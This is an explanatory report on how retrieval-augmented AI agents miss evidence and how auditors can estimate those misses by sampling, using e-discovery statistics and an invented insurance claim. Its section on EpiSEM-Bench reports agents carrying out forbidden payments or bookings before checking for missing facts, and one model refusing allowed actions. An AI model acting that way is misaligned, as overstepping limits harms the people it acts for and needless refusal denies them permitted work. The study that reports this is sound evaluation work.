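# Estimating the evidence that retrieval-augmented AI agents miss

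## What a retrieval agent's record leaves out

A retrieval-augmented agent is an AI system that searches a document collection, reads some of what it finds, and uses it to answer a question or make a decision. Companies use these agents for work that depends on material no language model was trained on, such as client files, internal research, regulatory filings, and recent news. The corpus is the full set of documents the agent could have searched. The retrieved set is the documents its searches returned, and the excluded pool is the rest of the corpus (lawyers also call it the "null set" or "discard pile").

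The software that runs an agent can log every query, every result and every document the agent opens. This log covers the retrieved set but not the excluded pool. This makes it hard for an overseer to judge whether a decision rested on adequate evidence, because the excluded pool is usually most of the corpus and may contain relevant documents.

### How the agent searches

Take an insurer whose agent must decide one claim, for water damage to a kitchen. The policy covers a sudden leak and excludes slow seepage. The insurer's store holds 200,000 documents, among them policies, emails, invoices, photographs and adjusters' notes. Over the course of its searches the agent retrieves 500 of them, and 30 of the 500 prove relevant to the claim. (The case is invented, figures included.)

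Before the claim arrives, indexing software splits each document into chunks, short passages that a search can return on their own, and stores them in a form it can match against a query. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, point out that the split points determine where a piece of evidence can appear. The system commits to them before anyone has asked a question, they note, when there is no way to tell whether they were chosen well.

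Retrieval systems match queries to passages in two main ways. Sparse retrieval, for which BM25 is the standard formula, searches for the query's exact words, so it works well for names and claim numbers but badly for paraphrases. Dense retrieval turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers and ranks passages by how close their numbers are to the query's, which finds paraphrases. Many systems run both and merge the rankings.

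After receiving the claim, the agent writes a query, and the retriever ranks the passages and returns the top few. The agent reads these extracts, then opens a document, writes another query, or stops and decides. In older systems, the designer fixed this sequence in advance. According to Tang and colleagues, a system is an agent if the model itself chooses whether to search, what to search for, and when to stop.

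In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran six agents through a plain version of this loop over a fixed corpus of about 100,000 documents. The agents had two tools. One returned the five top-ranked results for a query, each with an extract of at most 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the other fetched a document's full text. Depending on the model, the median number of searches per question ranged from 14 to 33, and the median number of documents opened ranged from one to three. Extracts filled 66–85% of the agents' working context and opened documents only 2–16%, so these agents judged most documents by an extract alone. Even the agent that saw the most documents saw only about 60 different ones per question, which left more than 99.9% of the corpus in the excluded pool.

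### What an overseer can check

The software that Liu and colleagues used recorded each agent's reasoning, its tool calls, what the tools returned and the final answer. An overseer can learn a good deal from such a record. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, use logs like these to define three events. A paper is "retrieved" when the search engine ranks it among its top results for a query, "exposed" when it appears in a list the model sees, and "inspected" when the agent tries to search inside it. With these definitions they could sort wrong answers by whether the agent never saw the right paper, saw it without opening it, or opened it and still got the answer wrong. But they could do so only because they had an answer key, which an insurer lacks. Each question in their benchmark had one known target paper, which they matched to the logs after the runs.

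Overseers most naturally check the citations in an agent's record, and these are worth checking. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether each citation's link works, whether the page is on the right topic, and whether it supports the specific facts stated. For the leading models tested, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of sources were on topic, but the sources supported the stated facts only 39–77% of the time. All three tests cover only sources the agent chose to cite.

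Suppose a plumber had inspected the same kitchen two years earlier and reported slow seepage under the sink, but the claims agent never finds the report. The agent approves the claim and cites twelve documents. All are real, on topic and accurately quoted, so the decision passes every citation check. The plumber's report is a material miss, meaning a relevant document that the agent did not use and that would have changed its decision.

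Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) note in *Re:CAP*, a JPMorgan Chase study, that two popular evaluation tools, RAGAS and ARES, also cannot detect what the retriever failed to return, because they score how faithful an answer is to the retrieved text and how relevant that text is. In the study's example, a research assistant uses the policy statement and the lead news story to answer a question about a central-bank announcement. The answer is faithful to both sources but misses the updated projections, the press-conference transcript and the recorded dissents, which are all in the same corpus.

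Reading the log more closely helps somewhat. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave language models the full logs of 1,243 failed searches, told them that the answer was wrong, and asked them to find the decisive error, name its cause and propose a repair. The models had no access to the web or to the right answer. One of the six causes they could choose was a gap in search coverage, so a log can expose a careless search, such as one that never tried an obvious condition in the question. Still, the best system completed the whole task in only 32.3% of cases. The task was also made easier by including only failures that human annotators could explain from the log alone, which would exclude a careful search that happened to miss the plumber's report.

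### Five ways to lose a document

The report could have gone missing at any of five points. The usual way to look for missed evidence is to draw documents at random from the excluded pool and have an assessor (a person or a model) judge each one. This method can find documents lost at only some of those points.

**The document was never in the corpus.** Perhaps the plumber never sent the report to the insurer, or whoever assembled the agent's store left out the mailbox it arrived in. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (2024), an early catalogue drawn from case studies, lists missing content first and notes that a system may answer anyway if the question resembles what its documents cover. Lawyers lose documents in the same way. In *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, Oard and Webber (2013) describe how parties narrow a collection by person,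 date and file type before anyone searches it, which can drop an email copied to an employee nobody thought was connected with the case. Any recall figure they compute afterwards covers only the narrowed collection. Sampling the excluded pool cannot find such a document, because the pool is part of the corpus. Only a check on how the insurer built the store could find it.

**It was in the corpus but not properly indexed.** The report may be a scan, or an attachment the indexing software could not open. Microsoft's *Partially indexed items in Content search* lists unsupported file types and unopenable attachments as ordinary reasons why part of an office archive is not indexed. Microsoft also documents that an email stays unsearchable if someone moves it into an unindexed folder and later moves it back. *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* (2026) compared programs that convert company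 documents into text for agents, and found that every program produced well-formed output for every document and never reported anything missing, even where it had dropped cues the document's author had included. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (2026), on software that reads text from page images, found that a lost strikethrough or a table broken across two pages can seriously harm retrieval even when the software recognises nearly every character. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives a case in which the search returned a chunk of the right document, but splitting the document into chunks had cut off the words that described the product as an online booking platform.

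Sampling can catch a file lost in indexing, such as the plumber's scan, if the auditor draws the sample from the store's own list of files and the assessor looks at the originals. A sample drawn from the index cannot contain a file that never entered it, and an assessor who reads only the converted text sees the same damaged version the agent would have seen.

**The search never returned the report.** The agent may have searched for "burst pipe" and "sudden leak" when the plumber had written "weeping joint", or the report may have matched but ranked 40th in a search that returned five results. Liu and colleagues call this a retrieval gap. The gap can be large. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best agent found about 21% of the papers that experts had cited, and the best in a re-test with other agents found about 25%. Sometimes the log contains a hint of the gap. *SciExplore* (2026) describes an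 agent that had to find mutations in a particular gene linked to amyloid deposits in the brain. It ran one reasonable search, saw no direct match on the first page of results, concluded that no such evidence existed, and stopped. More often, the log shows a series of sensible queries and no sign of a problem.

Sampling the excluded pool is better at detecting this loss than other losses, because a random draw does not depend on anyone's choice of words. Joshi and colleagues instead ask the same retriever further questions about topics the first answer left out. This can recover documents that the original query would not reach at any practical depth, but it cannot recover a file that is missing from the index.

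**The agent may never open a paper that its search returned.** Li and Zhao found this to be the most common outcome when their agent wrote short keyword queries. On 277 of 540 questions, the right paper appeared in the results, the agent made no attempt to look inside it, and the answer was wrong. Rank explains only part of this, because even when the paper first appeared among the top five results, the agent looked inside it only about half the time. Of the 277 runs, 167 ended at a limit on length or number of turns, so the agent may sometimes have lacked the room to open the paper. But *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) traced a search in which two agents both retrieved the papers ranked first and fifth on their first attempt, and one agent kept only one of them in its final list while the other kept neither. The software between the retriever and the model can also lose evidence if it trims the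 results to fit and cuts out the passage that mattered. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) treats this "packing failure" as a separate category.

An unopened document is still part of the retrieved set, so a sample of the excluded pool will never include it. But the log lists it, and an assessor can review each of the claims agent's 500 results.

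**The agent read the evidence and ignored it.** Liu and colleagues count this as part of a "utilization gap", in which an agent retrieves evidence containing the answer but still answers incorrectly. To see how much of the problem lay in reading, they removed the search tools and gave the relevant documents directly to one model, GPT-4o, which still failed on 12.5% of the questions. Retrieving more can make this worse. In the *Systems-Level Analysis*, longer result lists brought the right passage into the model's context more often, but answer quality peaked at a moderate length and then fell. Sampling the excluded pool won't reveal this kind of miss either. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) work out the statistics of such sampling in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, and they say their guarantees do not cover evidence a model retrieved and then disregarded.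 Finding ignored evidence requires comparing what the agent opened with the reasons it gave. Scoring the final answer is not enough because, as Tang and colleagues note, a wrong answer looks the same whether the agent ignored the evidence or never had it.

### Why lawyers had to measure what they missed

E-discovery is the stage of a civil lawsuit in which one side must search its own electronic documents and hand over those that the other side's request covers. American law requires a reasonable search, proportionate to the sum in dispute, not a perfect one. But the requesting side cannot look inside the collection, and a court can penalise a party that hands over too little, so the searching side needs to be able to show that its search was adequate. At first, as Oard and Webber recount, junior lawyers read everything. When collections grew too large for that, firms filtered by keyword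 and read what matched, and later they turned to technology-assisted review (TAR), in which software trained on human judgments ranks or classifies the documents. Each step left more documents that no lawyer had read. In a study by Blair and Maron, lawyers in a real case searched until they believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents, but the estimate from a sample of the documents they had not retrieved was around 20%.

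Reviewers can rarely read the whole excluded pool. In the TREC Legal Track, a series of public experiments on legal search, reviewers averaged between 20 and 25 documents an hour in the years Oard and Webber report. At that pace, one person would need 20 to 25 hours to read the claims agent's 500 results for a single claim, and about 8,000 to 10,000 hours to read the other 199,500 documents.

### Counting the misses

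The usual measures all come from one table of counts. The table for the claims agent is below, where *m* is the number of relevant documents the search missed.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved set | 30 | 470 | 500 |
| Excluded pool | *m* | 199,500 − *m* | 199,500 |
| Corpus | 30 + *m* | 199,970 − *m* | 200,000 |

Precision, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, is 30/500, or 6%. It is the only one of the four measures the insurer can work out from the retrieved set.

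Recall is the share of all relevant documents in the corpus that the search found. If the search found 30 relevant documents and missed *m*, recall is 30/(30 + *m*), which is 75% when *m* is 10 and 10% when *m* is 270. The log would be identical in both cases, and Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that judging only the retrieved documents can never rule out the lower recall.

Prevalence, which lawyers call richness, is the share of the corpus that is relevant, or (30 + *m*)/200,000. The elusion rate is the share of the excluded pool that is relevant, or *m*/199,500. Lawyers estimate it with an elusion test, which draws a random sample from that pool. The test is appealing because the relevant share of the sample directly estimates the elusion rate.

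A low elusion rate can be misleading, however. Oard and Webber warn that in a large collection with few relevant documents, a search could find none of them and still have a low elusion rate. For the claims agent, an elusion rate of 0.1% across 199,500 documents means about 200 relevant documents were missed. The agent found 30, so its recall is about 13%. When relevant documents are this scarce, an elusion rate is of little use until it is converted into a count of missed documents and compared with the number found.

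All four measures also give every relevant document the same weight. That suits American discovery, where a document has to be relevant to the request but need not matter to the outcome. It works less well for the insurer, because an agent could find 30 of 31 relevant documents, a recall of 97%, and still miss the plumber's report.

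## How much evidence agents miss and when it changes the answer

The insurer can't calculate its agent's recall, but researchers can do so on a benchmark, where someone has already identified the relevant documents for each question. Agents' recall on these benchmarks ranges from about 3% to 94%, depending on the agent, the search engine, the size of the corpus and what the benchmark's makers counted as relevant. An agent can still answer correctly with low recall or incorrectly with high recall.

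### Recall on a fixed corpus

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides a fixed corpus of 100,195 web documents for 830 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts with short answers. The researchers gave each question and its answer to OpenAI's o3 model, which searched the web for pages supporting each clue in the question. Student annotators then spent more than 400 hours checking that the pages supported every clue and that a person could answer the question from them. Each question has 6.1 evidence documents on average. Most of the other documents are distractors, which the researchers collected by searching the web for parts of each question.

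They first tested search engines without an agent. They entered each full question as a single query and measured what share of the question's evidence documents appeared in the top 5, 100 and 1,000 results.

| Search method | Top 5 | Top 100 | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (exact words) | 1.2% | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (dense) | 14.5% | 47.7% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B, corpus enlarged to 9.8 million documents | 11.6% | 37.6% | 64.2% |

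Even the better method put only about one in seven evidence documents in the top five results, the only ones the agents in this study could see. An agent that read the top 1,000 results, or 1% of the corpus, would still miss almost a quarter of the evidence. Recall fell further when the researchers added millions of general web pages, because some of the new pages outranked the evidence.

Agents find much more of the evidence than a single query does because they search repeatedly and reword their queries. With the dense retriever, GPT-5 averaged about 22 searches per question, found 79% of the evidence documents and answered 70% of the questions correctly. With BM25, it found 62% of the documents and answered 56% of the questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 made about ten searches per question with the dense retriever, found 51% of the documents and answered 36% of the questions correctly.

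Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence documents directly. It answered 93% of the questions correctly, compared with 35% when it searched with the dense retriever. This suggests that most of its errors came from the search, although the supplied documents included no distractors, which made them easier to read.

The newest results are higher still. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested three harnesses, the programs that run an agent's searches and decide how much of each result the model sees. With the paper's own harness, GPT-5.4 found 94.5% of the evidence documents and answered 94.9% of the questions. With another, the same model found 81.5% and answered 84.7%, though both harnesses searched the same index.

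Performance was worse on a larger corpus. On 232 questions about 6.1 million Wikipedia articles, GPT-5.4 with the better harness found 58% of the relevant articles and answered 51% of the questions. The insurer's store is closer in size to the smaller corpus, but it contains scans and email threads rather than clean web text, so neither figure is a safe estimate for the claims agent.

### Recall against experts' reading lists

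Recall is much lower on open-ended research tasks. *TaxoBench* gave seven commercial agents the topics of 72 highly cited surveys of language-model research and compared the papers each agent listed with 3,815 papers cited in those surveys. The best agent, o3, reached 21% recall, or about 11 of the 53 papers in an average survey. The other six found between 3% and 15%. The newer agents that reached up to 25% in the re-test gained recall mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision.

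It is hard to tell how much these misses matter. A survey cites some papers because they are essential and others as examples of a large group, and an agent that picks a different example gets no credit. The agents with better retrieval also organised the field more like the experts did (rank correlation of 0.89). But the correlation covers only seven agents, and the better ones may simply have been better at both tasks.

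### Why an agent can miss most of the evidence and still be right

Vuong and colleagues also tested 57 of the BrowseComp-Plus questions on ClimbMix, a collection of 553 million web documents assembled for training language models. GPT-5.4 found only 20.4% of the relevant documents but answered 68.4% of the questions. The researchers explain that many ClimbMix documents state the same facts and that the relevance labels include duplicates. The 57 questions have 6,695 relevant documents, or about 117 each, compared with about six each in the original benchmark. If an agent has already found one page with a person's birth date, finding forty more would raise its recall without adding new information.

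Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) released the ClimbMix version, described in *CMASS*, in August 2026 and extended it in October to 423 questions from four benchmarks. They split each question into "hops", the separate facts or steps needed to reach and justify the answer, and recorded which documents support each hop, so they can measure how many hops an agent covers as well as how many documents it finds. On questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several documents, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol retrieved 17% of the relevant documents but covered 90% of the hops and answered 95% of the questions correctly. On 80 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, it retrieved 12% of the relevant documents, covered 76% of the hops and answered 85% of the questions correctly.

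Another explanation, besides repetition, is that the same model already knew or could work out many of the answers. With no search tools, it answered 90% of the HotpotQA questions and 53% of the BrowseComp-Plus ones. The claims agent can't rely on prior knowledge in this way, because no model has learned about this customer's plumbing from public text. Benchmark accuracy therefore probably overstates how well an agent copes when it misses private documents.

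Repetition also helps less when the task needs a complete list. One of the four benchmarks in *CMASS*, DeepSearchQA, asks for every item that meets some condition. Google's Gemma 4 31B answered 38% of these questions correctly when it had to name every item, and 54% when a correct partial list also counted. An insurer adding up a customer's earlier claims would have the same problem, because each missing claim file changes the total.

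In some cases, the agent with higher recall did worse. On Total Recall QA, which includes many questions about counts and other totals, Gemma retrieved 17% of the relevant documents and the smaller Qwen 3.5 9B retrieved 19%, compared with 11% for GPT-6.1 Sol. They also covered more of the hops, but they answered only 66% and 57% of the questions, compared with 94% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues tested whether better evidence would have helped GPT-6.1 Sol on the 34 questions it had answered wrongly with search. They switched off its tools and gave it the relevant documents, and it answered 32 correctly. They point out that this does not show whether the original errors came from missing evidence or from faulty reasoning over evidence the model had already retrieved. They also ran each condition only once, so the model might have got some of the 32 right on a second attempt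 without being given the documents.

### Sufficient evidence

These results suggest checking whether an agent had enough evidence, as well as what share of the relevant documents it found. Evidence is sufficient if it supports an answer to the question. *Sufficient Context* (2024) uses a prompt that gives a language model a question and some documents and asks whether the context is "sufficient to infer the answer to the question".

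Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Complement*, give a definition that a program can score. They developed it for coding agents, but it applies to other agents that gather evidence in steps. Experts list what the agent's next decision requires and, for each requirement, the pieces of evidence that could meet it. Let *R* be the set of documents the agent has, *A*ⱼ the set of documents that can meet requirement *j*, and *q*ⱼ the number of them it needs, usually one. Then:

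- the evidence is complete if |*R* ∩ *A*ⱼ| ≥ *q*ⱼ for every requirement *j*
- recall is |*R* ∩ *A*| / |*A*|, where *A* contains all the documents in any *A*ⱼ

Suppose 30 documents are relevant to an insurance claim: two copies of the policy, 26 invoices and emails that each give the repair cost, and two copies of an adjuster's report on the cause. An agent that misses only the two copies of the report has a recall of 28/30, or 93%, but its evidence is incomplete. An agent that finds just one document of each kind has a recall of 3/30, or 10%, and its evidence is complete.

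Complete evidence is harder to find when a decision has more requirements. In tests by Feng and colleagues, the strongest existing retrieval method returned a complete set of evidence in its first five results for 79% of decisions with one requirement, but only 36% of those with three or more. The researchers ensured that the candidates always included a complete set.

Systems also give wrong answers more often when their evidence is incomplete. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that answer questions about long conversation histories. An existing system retrieved all the needed evidence for 68.8% of questions and answered about 93% of those correctly. Its overall accuracy was 81%, which implies it answered about half of the remaining questions correctly. A new method that retrieved more of the evidence raised overall accuracy to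 91%, and 98% of the net gain came from questions where the older system's evidence had been incomplete.

A sufficiency check considers only the documents the agent has, which is a serious weakness for an overseer. The claims agent's twelve cited documents may be enough to infer that the leak was sudden, so they would pass the check, but the decision would still be wrong because of the plumber's report of slow seepage, which the agent missed. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues addressed this problem in their questions by requiring evidence against every plausible alternative answer they could find. In the questions about lists and totals, about 35% of the hops serve only to rule something out. They describe their search for alternatives as best-effort, since nobody could check all 553 million documents for another candidate.

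### What agents do when a fact is missing

*EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an agent has to act without a fact that matters. It contains 300 pairs of tasks in six areas, including finance, travel and cloud computing. The tasks in a pair have the same request and tools, but the facts make the action forbidden in one (the unsafe case) and allowed in the other (the safe case). In one pair, a user asks the agent to pay a supplier $42,800. The approver's limit for a single payment is $30,000 in the unsafe case and $50,000 in the safe case. The pairing stops an agent from scoring well by refusing everything.

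The researchers then removed facts from the tools' responses. When the agent looked up the payment policy, it still saw the approver's role and the currency, but not the limit, however often it looked. Everything it read was true but could still mislead it. In a travel task, for example, the agent saw a base price of $4,380 and a budget of $4,800, but not the $520 in mandatory taxes that put the trip over budget.

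Each of ten models did the tasks with all the facts and then with facts removed. In some runs the agent could also choose to use an audit tool, which returned every removed fact in response to one valid query.

| Model | Unsafe action with all facts | Unsafe action with facts removed | Queried the audit tool | Acted before querying | Right in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 3.0% | 21.0% | 83.4% | 0.7% | 30.5% |
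| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 5.3% | 33.3% | 48.4% | 7.0% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4.0% | 45.7% | 91.7% | 0.8% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 13.7% | 65.0% | 81.3% | 3.5% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 12.0% | 53.7% | 73.6% | 5.8% | 42.0% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Flash | 28.0% | 86.0% | 49.4% | 21.9% | 18.2% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 59.3% | 88.0% | 43.2% | 38.0% | 4.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 62.7% | 88.3% | 22.8% | 52.9% | 10.4% |
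| Qwen3-14B | 77.3% | 97.3% | 16.3% | 72.0% | 3.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 75.7% | 88.3% | 1.7% | 74.7% | 0.0% |

The first two columns of figures are shares of the 300 tasks. With facts removed, tasks often had several runs, and a task counts as unsafe if the model took the forbidden action in any of them. This makes the effect look larger than it would in a single run. For example, GPT-6-Luna acted unsafely on 21.0% of tasks but in only 7.9% of runs, averaged across tasks. By the per-run measure, all ten models still acted unsafely more often with facts removed, although the difference for GLM-4.7-Flash was negligible.

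The next two columns come from unsafe cases in which the audit tool was available. The rate at which agents sought the missing facts ranged from 1.7% for GLM-4.7-Flash to 91.7% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. GLM-4.7-Flash carried out the action first about three-quarters of the time.

Asking for the missing facts did not guarantee the right decision, either. A model counted as right in both cases only if it recovered the facts, refused the forbidden action and completed the allowed one. The best model did this 58.4% of the time. GPT-6-Luna usually asked for the missing facts, but it often refused even when those facts showed that the action was allowed.

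To save money and time, Zhang and colleagues tested only small, fast versions of the GPT and Claude models, and the larger versions may do better. But their agents also had an easier job than the claims agent. A payment policy that states no limit looks incomplete, which gives a careful agent a reason to ask, whereas the insurer's file doesn't look incomplete without the plumber's report. Their agents also had one query that was certain to recover everything, while the claims agent has no query that is certain to find the report.

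### Testing whether a miss was material

If an auditor finds a relevant document that the agent missed, they can check whether it affects the decision by running the decision twice, once on the agent's original evidence and once with the missed document added. The auditor has to add the document directly, because an agent that searches again may miss it again.

A single re-run is unreliable because agents do not always decide the same way twice. Suppose the claims agent denies the claim in 10% of runs on its original evidence. Two such runs will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), so a useless document would often appear material. The auditor needs to run the agent many times with the document and many times without it, then compare the results. If the agent denies the claim in 2 of 20 runs without the plumber's report and in 17 of 20 with it, the report is clearly material.

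Adding any document also makes the evidence longer, which can affect the decision too. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem in the experiment closest to a re-run test. They gave two language models the evidence for 52 code repairs and asked them to point to the code that needed changing. When the researchers replaced one required piece of evidence with other code, the models' precision fell by 11 to 12 points. An auditor can use the same control by adding an irrelevant document of similar length to the runs without the plumber's report.

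Testing documents one at a time can mislead if the agent missed several. Two documents may matter only together, such as a report that identifies the kitchen by a job number and an invoice that links the number to the address. If the store holds three copies of the plumber's report, each copy will test as material although the agent missed only one fact. Zhang and colleagues handled combinations by removing one fact, then two, and so on, until the agent acted unsafely or they had tried every combination. No task had more than seven critical facts, so each had at most 128 combinations. Ten missed documents would have 1,024 combinations, and each would need repeated runs.

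The test also shows only how the document affects this agent's decision, not how it should affect it. Given all the facts, MiMo-V2.5-Pro still took the forbidden action in 59% of unsafe cases. Adding a missing fact will often not change such an agent's decision, however important the fact is. So when a re-run gives the same decision, someone who understands the claim still has to judge whether the document was unimportant or the agent ignored it. The test cannot find missed documents, so in an audit it comes after sampling has found one.

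### A field evaluation from the UK asylum system

The UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) comes close to measuring omissions in real decisions. It covers pilots, between May and December 2024, of two tools for caseworkers, who still make the decisions. One tool summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other searches the department's country policy information and summarises what it finds.

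In the pilot, technical specialists checked every interview summary before caseworkers used it and rejected 9% as inaccurate or missing information. The evaluation does not separate the two faults, so the share with omissions could be anywhere up to 9%. Caseworkers handled the affected cases as usual, without a summary. Reviewers later checked a sample of decisions and found similar quality with and without the tool. But because this comparison excluded the rejected summaries, it cannot show how their omissions would have affected decisions.

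Users of the policy search tool reported that it gave sufficient information and references for 82% of queries. This figure may overstate how complete the answers were, because a caseworker who does not know what the policy library contains may be satisfied with an answer that leaves out an important passage. But the Home Office required caseworkers to open the full policy document, which gave them some chance of noticing such omissions.

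Some caseworkers complained that the interview summaries did not show where in the transcript the information came from. A legal opinion reported in 2026 by EIN, an immigration-law website, raises the broader concern that both tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" instead of just organising the original sources.

The rejected summaries could have been used in a direct test, with one group of caseworkers deciding cases from the faulty summaries and another deciding the same cases from the full transcripts. As an exercise, this would not have affected any applicant, but the evaluation reports no such comparison.

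## Estimating missed evidence by sampling the documents not retrieved

A random sample of the documents not retrieved can turn up relevant ones that the search missed. It also puts an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the total number missed, even if the sample contains no relevant documents.

The recall the auditor can demonstrate depends heavily on how many relevant documents the search found. In both cases below, the auditor samples 3,000 documents. Lawyers who found 18,000 relevant documents can show that their recall is at least 88%, while the insurer, whose agent found 30, can show only that its recall is at least 13%.

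Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari derive these limits and prove how many documents an audit must examine. Their main results assume that the assessor judges every sampled document correctly, but real assessors make mistakes.

### Why judging the retrieved documents is not enough

Suppose an auditor judges only the retrieved documents and uses those judgments to set an upper limit on the number of relevant documents missed. To be valid, the auditor's method must give a limit at or above the true number at least 95% of the time, whichever documents are relevant.

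The same 500 retrieved documents, 30 of them relevant, could come from two different versions of the insurer's store. In one, the search missed nothing, and in the other, all 199,500 excluded documents are relevant. The auditor has the same information in both cases, so the method gives the same answers. To be valid when all the excluded documents are relevant, it must give 199,500 at least 95% of the time. It must then give 199,500 just as often when the search missed nothing, which makes it useless.

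It is implausible that all 199,500 documents are relevant to one kitchen leak, but the auditor can rule this out only by judging documents from the excluded pool or by making an assumption about the pool. The auditor could assume that relevance keeps declining down the search ranking as it did near the top. Webber (2012) remarks in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that extending such a curve from depth one hundred to depth one million "requires some courage".

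### Turning a sample into an upper bound

The simplest case is a clean sample, one with no relevant documents. If the elusion rate is *q*, each random draw has a 1 − *q* chance of being irrelevant, and *n* independent draws have a (1 − *q*)ⁿ chance of all being irrelevant. The auditor chooses an error rate α, usually 5%, and rules out every elusion rate that would have made a clean sample less likely than α. The highest rate left is the upper confidence bound:

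*q* = 1 − α^(1/*n*)

For 3,000 documents and α = 0.05, this is 0.0998%. A quick approximation at 95% confidence is 3/*n*, known as the rule of three.

The 95% means that if the auditor drew many samples from the same pool and calculated a bound from each, at most 5% of the bounds would be below the true elusion rate. When a sample is clean, the best estimate is that no documents were missed, and the bound is the highest elusion rate that remains plausible.

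If the sample contains *k* relevant documents, the auditor uses the chance of finding *k* or fewer, which the binomial distribution gives:

P(*k* or fewer) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *q*ⁱ (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 0 to *k*

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* documents from *n*. The upper bound, called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the largest *q* for which this probability is at least α. For *k* = 0, it reduces to the formula above.

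The binomial calculation treats the draws as independent, as if the auditor returned each document to the pool before drawing the next. Real auditors do not judge the same document twice, and the hypergeometric distribution accounts for this. If *m* of the *N*₀ documents in the excluded pool are relevant, the chance of a clean sample is:

P(clean sample) = C(*N*₀ − *m*, *n*) / C(*N*₀, *n*)

The bound is the largest *m* for which this probability is at least α. When the sample is a small part of the pool, the two methods give nearly the same bound. For a clean sample of 3,000 from the claims agent's excluded pool, the binomial bound is 199 missed documents and the hypergeometric bound is 197. The difference matters more for large samples. After a clean sample of half the pool or more, the binomial bound can be five missed documents when the hypergeometric bound is three.

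### The same sample size in a lawsuit and an insurance claim

In a hypothetical lawsuit, lawyers have reviewed everything their search retrieved and found 18,000 relevant documents. They then sample 3,000 of the 180,000 documents the search did not retrieve and find that 30 are relevant.

- The estimated elusion rate is 30/3,000, or 1%, so they estimate that the search missed 1,800 documents.
- Estimated recall is 18,000/19,800, or 91%.
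- The 95% upper bound on the elusion rate is 1.35%, or about 2,440 documents.
- The lowest plausible recall is therefore 18,000/20,440, or 88%.

The claims agent found 30 relevant documents and excluded 199,500. The insurer also samples 3,000, and none is relevant.

- The estimated number of missed documents is zero, so estimated recall is 100%.
- The 95% upper bound is 197 missed documents.
- The lowest plausible recall is 30/227, or 13%.

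The insurer's sample is much weaker evidence of a thorough search than the lawyers' sample, even though its result looks better. The insurer's agent could have missed 197 documents, more than six times the number it found. The lawyers could have missed 2,440, but they found 18,000.

A sample of this size is also unlikely to include any particular document. If the plumber's report is the only relevant document the agent missed, a sample of 3,000 from 199,500 documents has a 1.5% chance of including it.

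The table shows what the insurer could demonstrate with clean samples of other sizes, using the hypergeometric bound and a reading speed of 20 to 25 documents an hour.

| Clean sample | Reading time (hours) | Most documents missed | Lowest plausible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 12–15 | 1,980 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 120–150 | 197 | 13% |
| 30,000 | 1,200–1,500 | 18 | 63% |
| 105,200 | 4,200–5,300 | 3 | 91% |

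### How many documents an audit has to examine

To show 90% recall, the insurer must show that the agent missed at most three relevant documents, because four misses would lower recall to 30/34, or 88%. A sample with no relevant documents rules out four misses only if it covers about 53% of the excluded pool, or 105,000 documents. If the sample contained one relevant document, it would have to cover about three-quarters of the pool.

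A cleverer audit would still require most of this work. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that ruling out *m* or more missed documents takes on the order of *N*₀/*m* judgments from the excluded pool, even if the auditor chooses each document in light of earlier judgments and also judges the entire retrieved set.

The proof starts with a pool that contains no relevant documents. Suppose the auditor examines *T* of them and passes the search. Now make *m* documents, chosen at random, relevant. The chance that any of them is among the *T* is at most *mT*/*N*₀. If none is, the auditor gets the same judgments as before and passes the search again, this time wrongly. A valid audit can make this mistake at most α of the time, so *T* cannot be much smaller than *N*₀/*m*. More exactly, if β is the highest acceptable chance of failing a search that missed nothing, then:

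average *T* ≥ (1 − α − β) × *N*₀/*m*

With α and β both at 5%, the insurer would need at least 45,000 judgments on average to rule out four misses. A simple random sample needs 105,000, so another method may need fewer, but no valid method could reduce the number to 3,000 without assumptions about where the relevant documents are.

The lawyers' task is much easier because they can miss 2,000 documents and still have 90% recall. A clean sample of about 270 would be enough, but if the true elusion rate is 1%, a sample that size has only about a 7% chance of being clean. A test that requires a clean sample would therefore usually fail their search, even though its recall is 91%.

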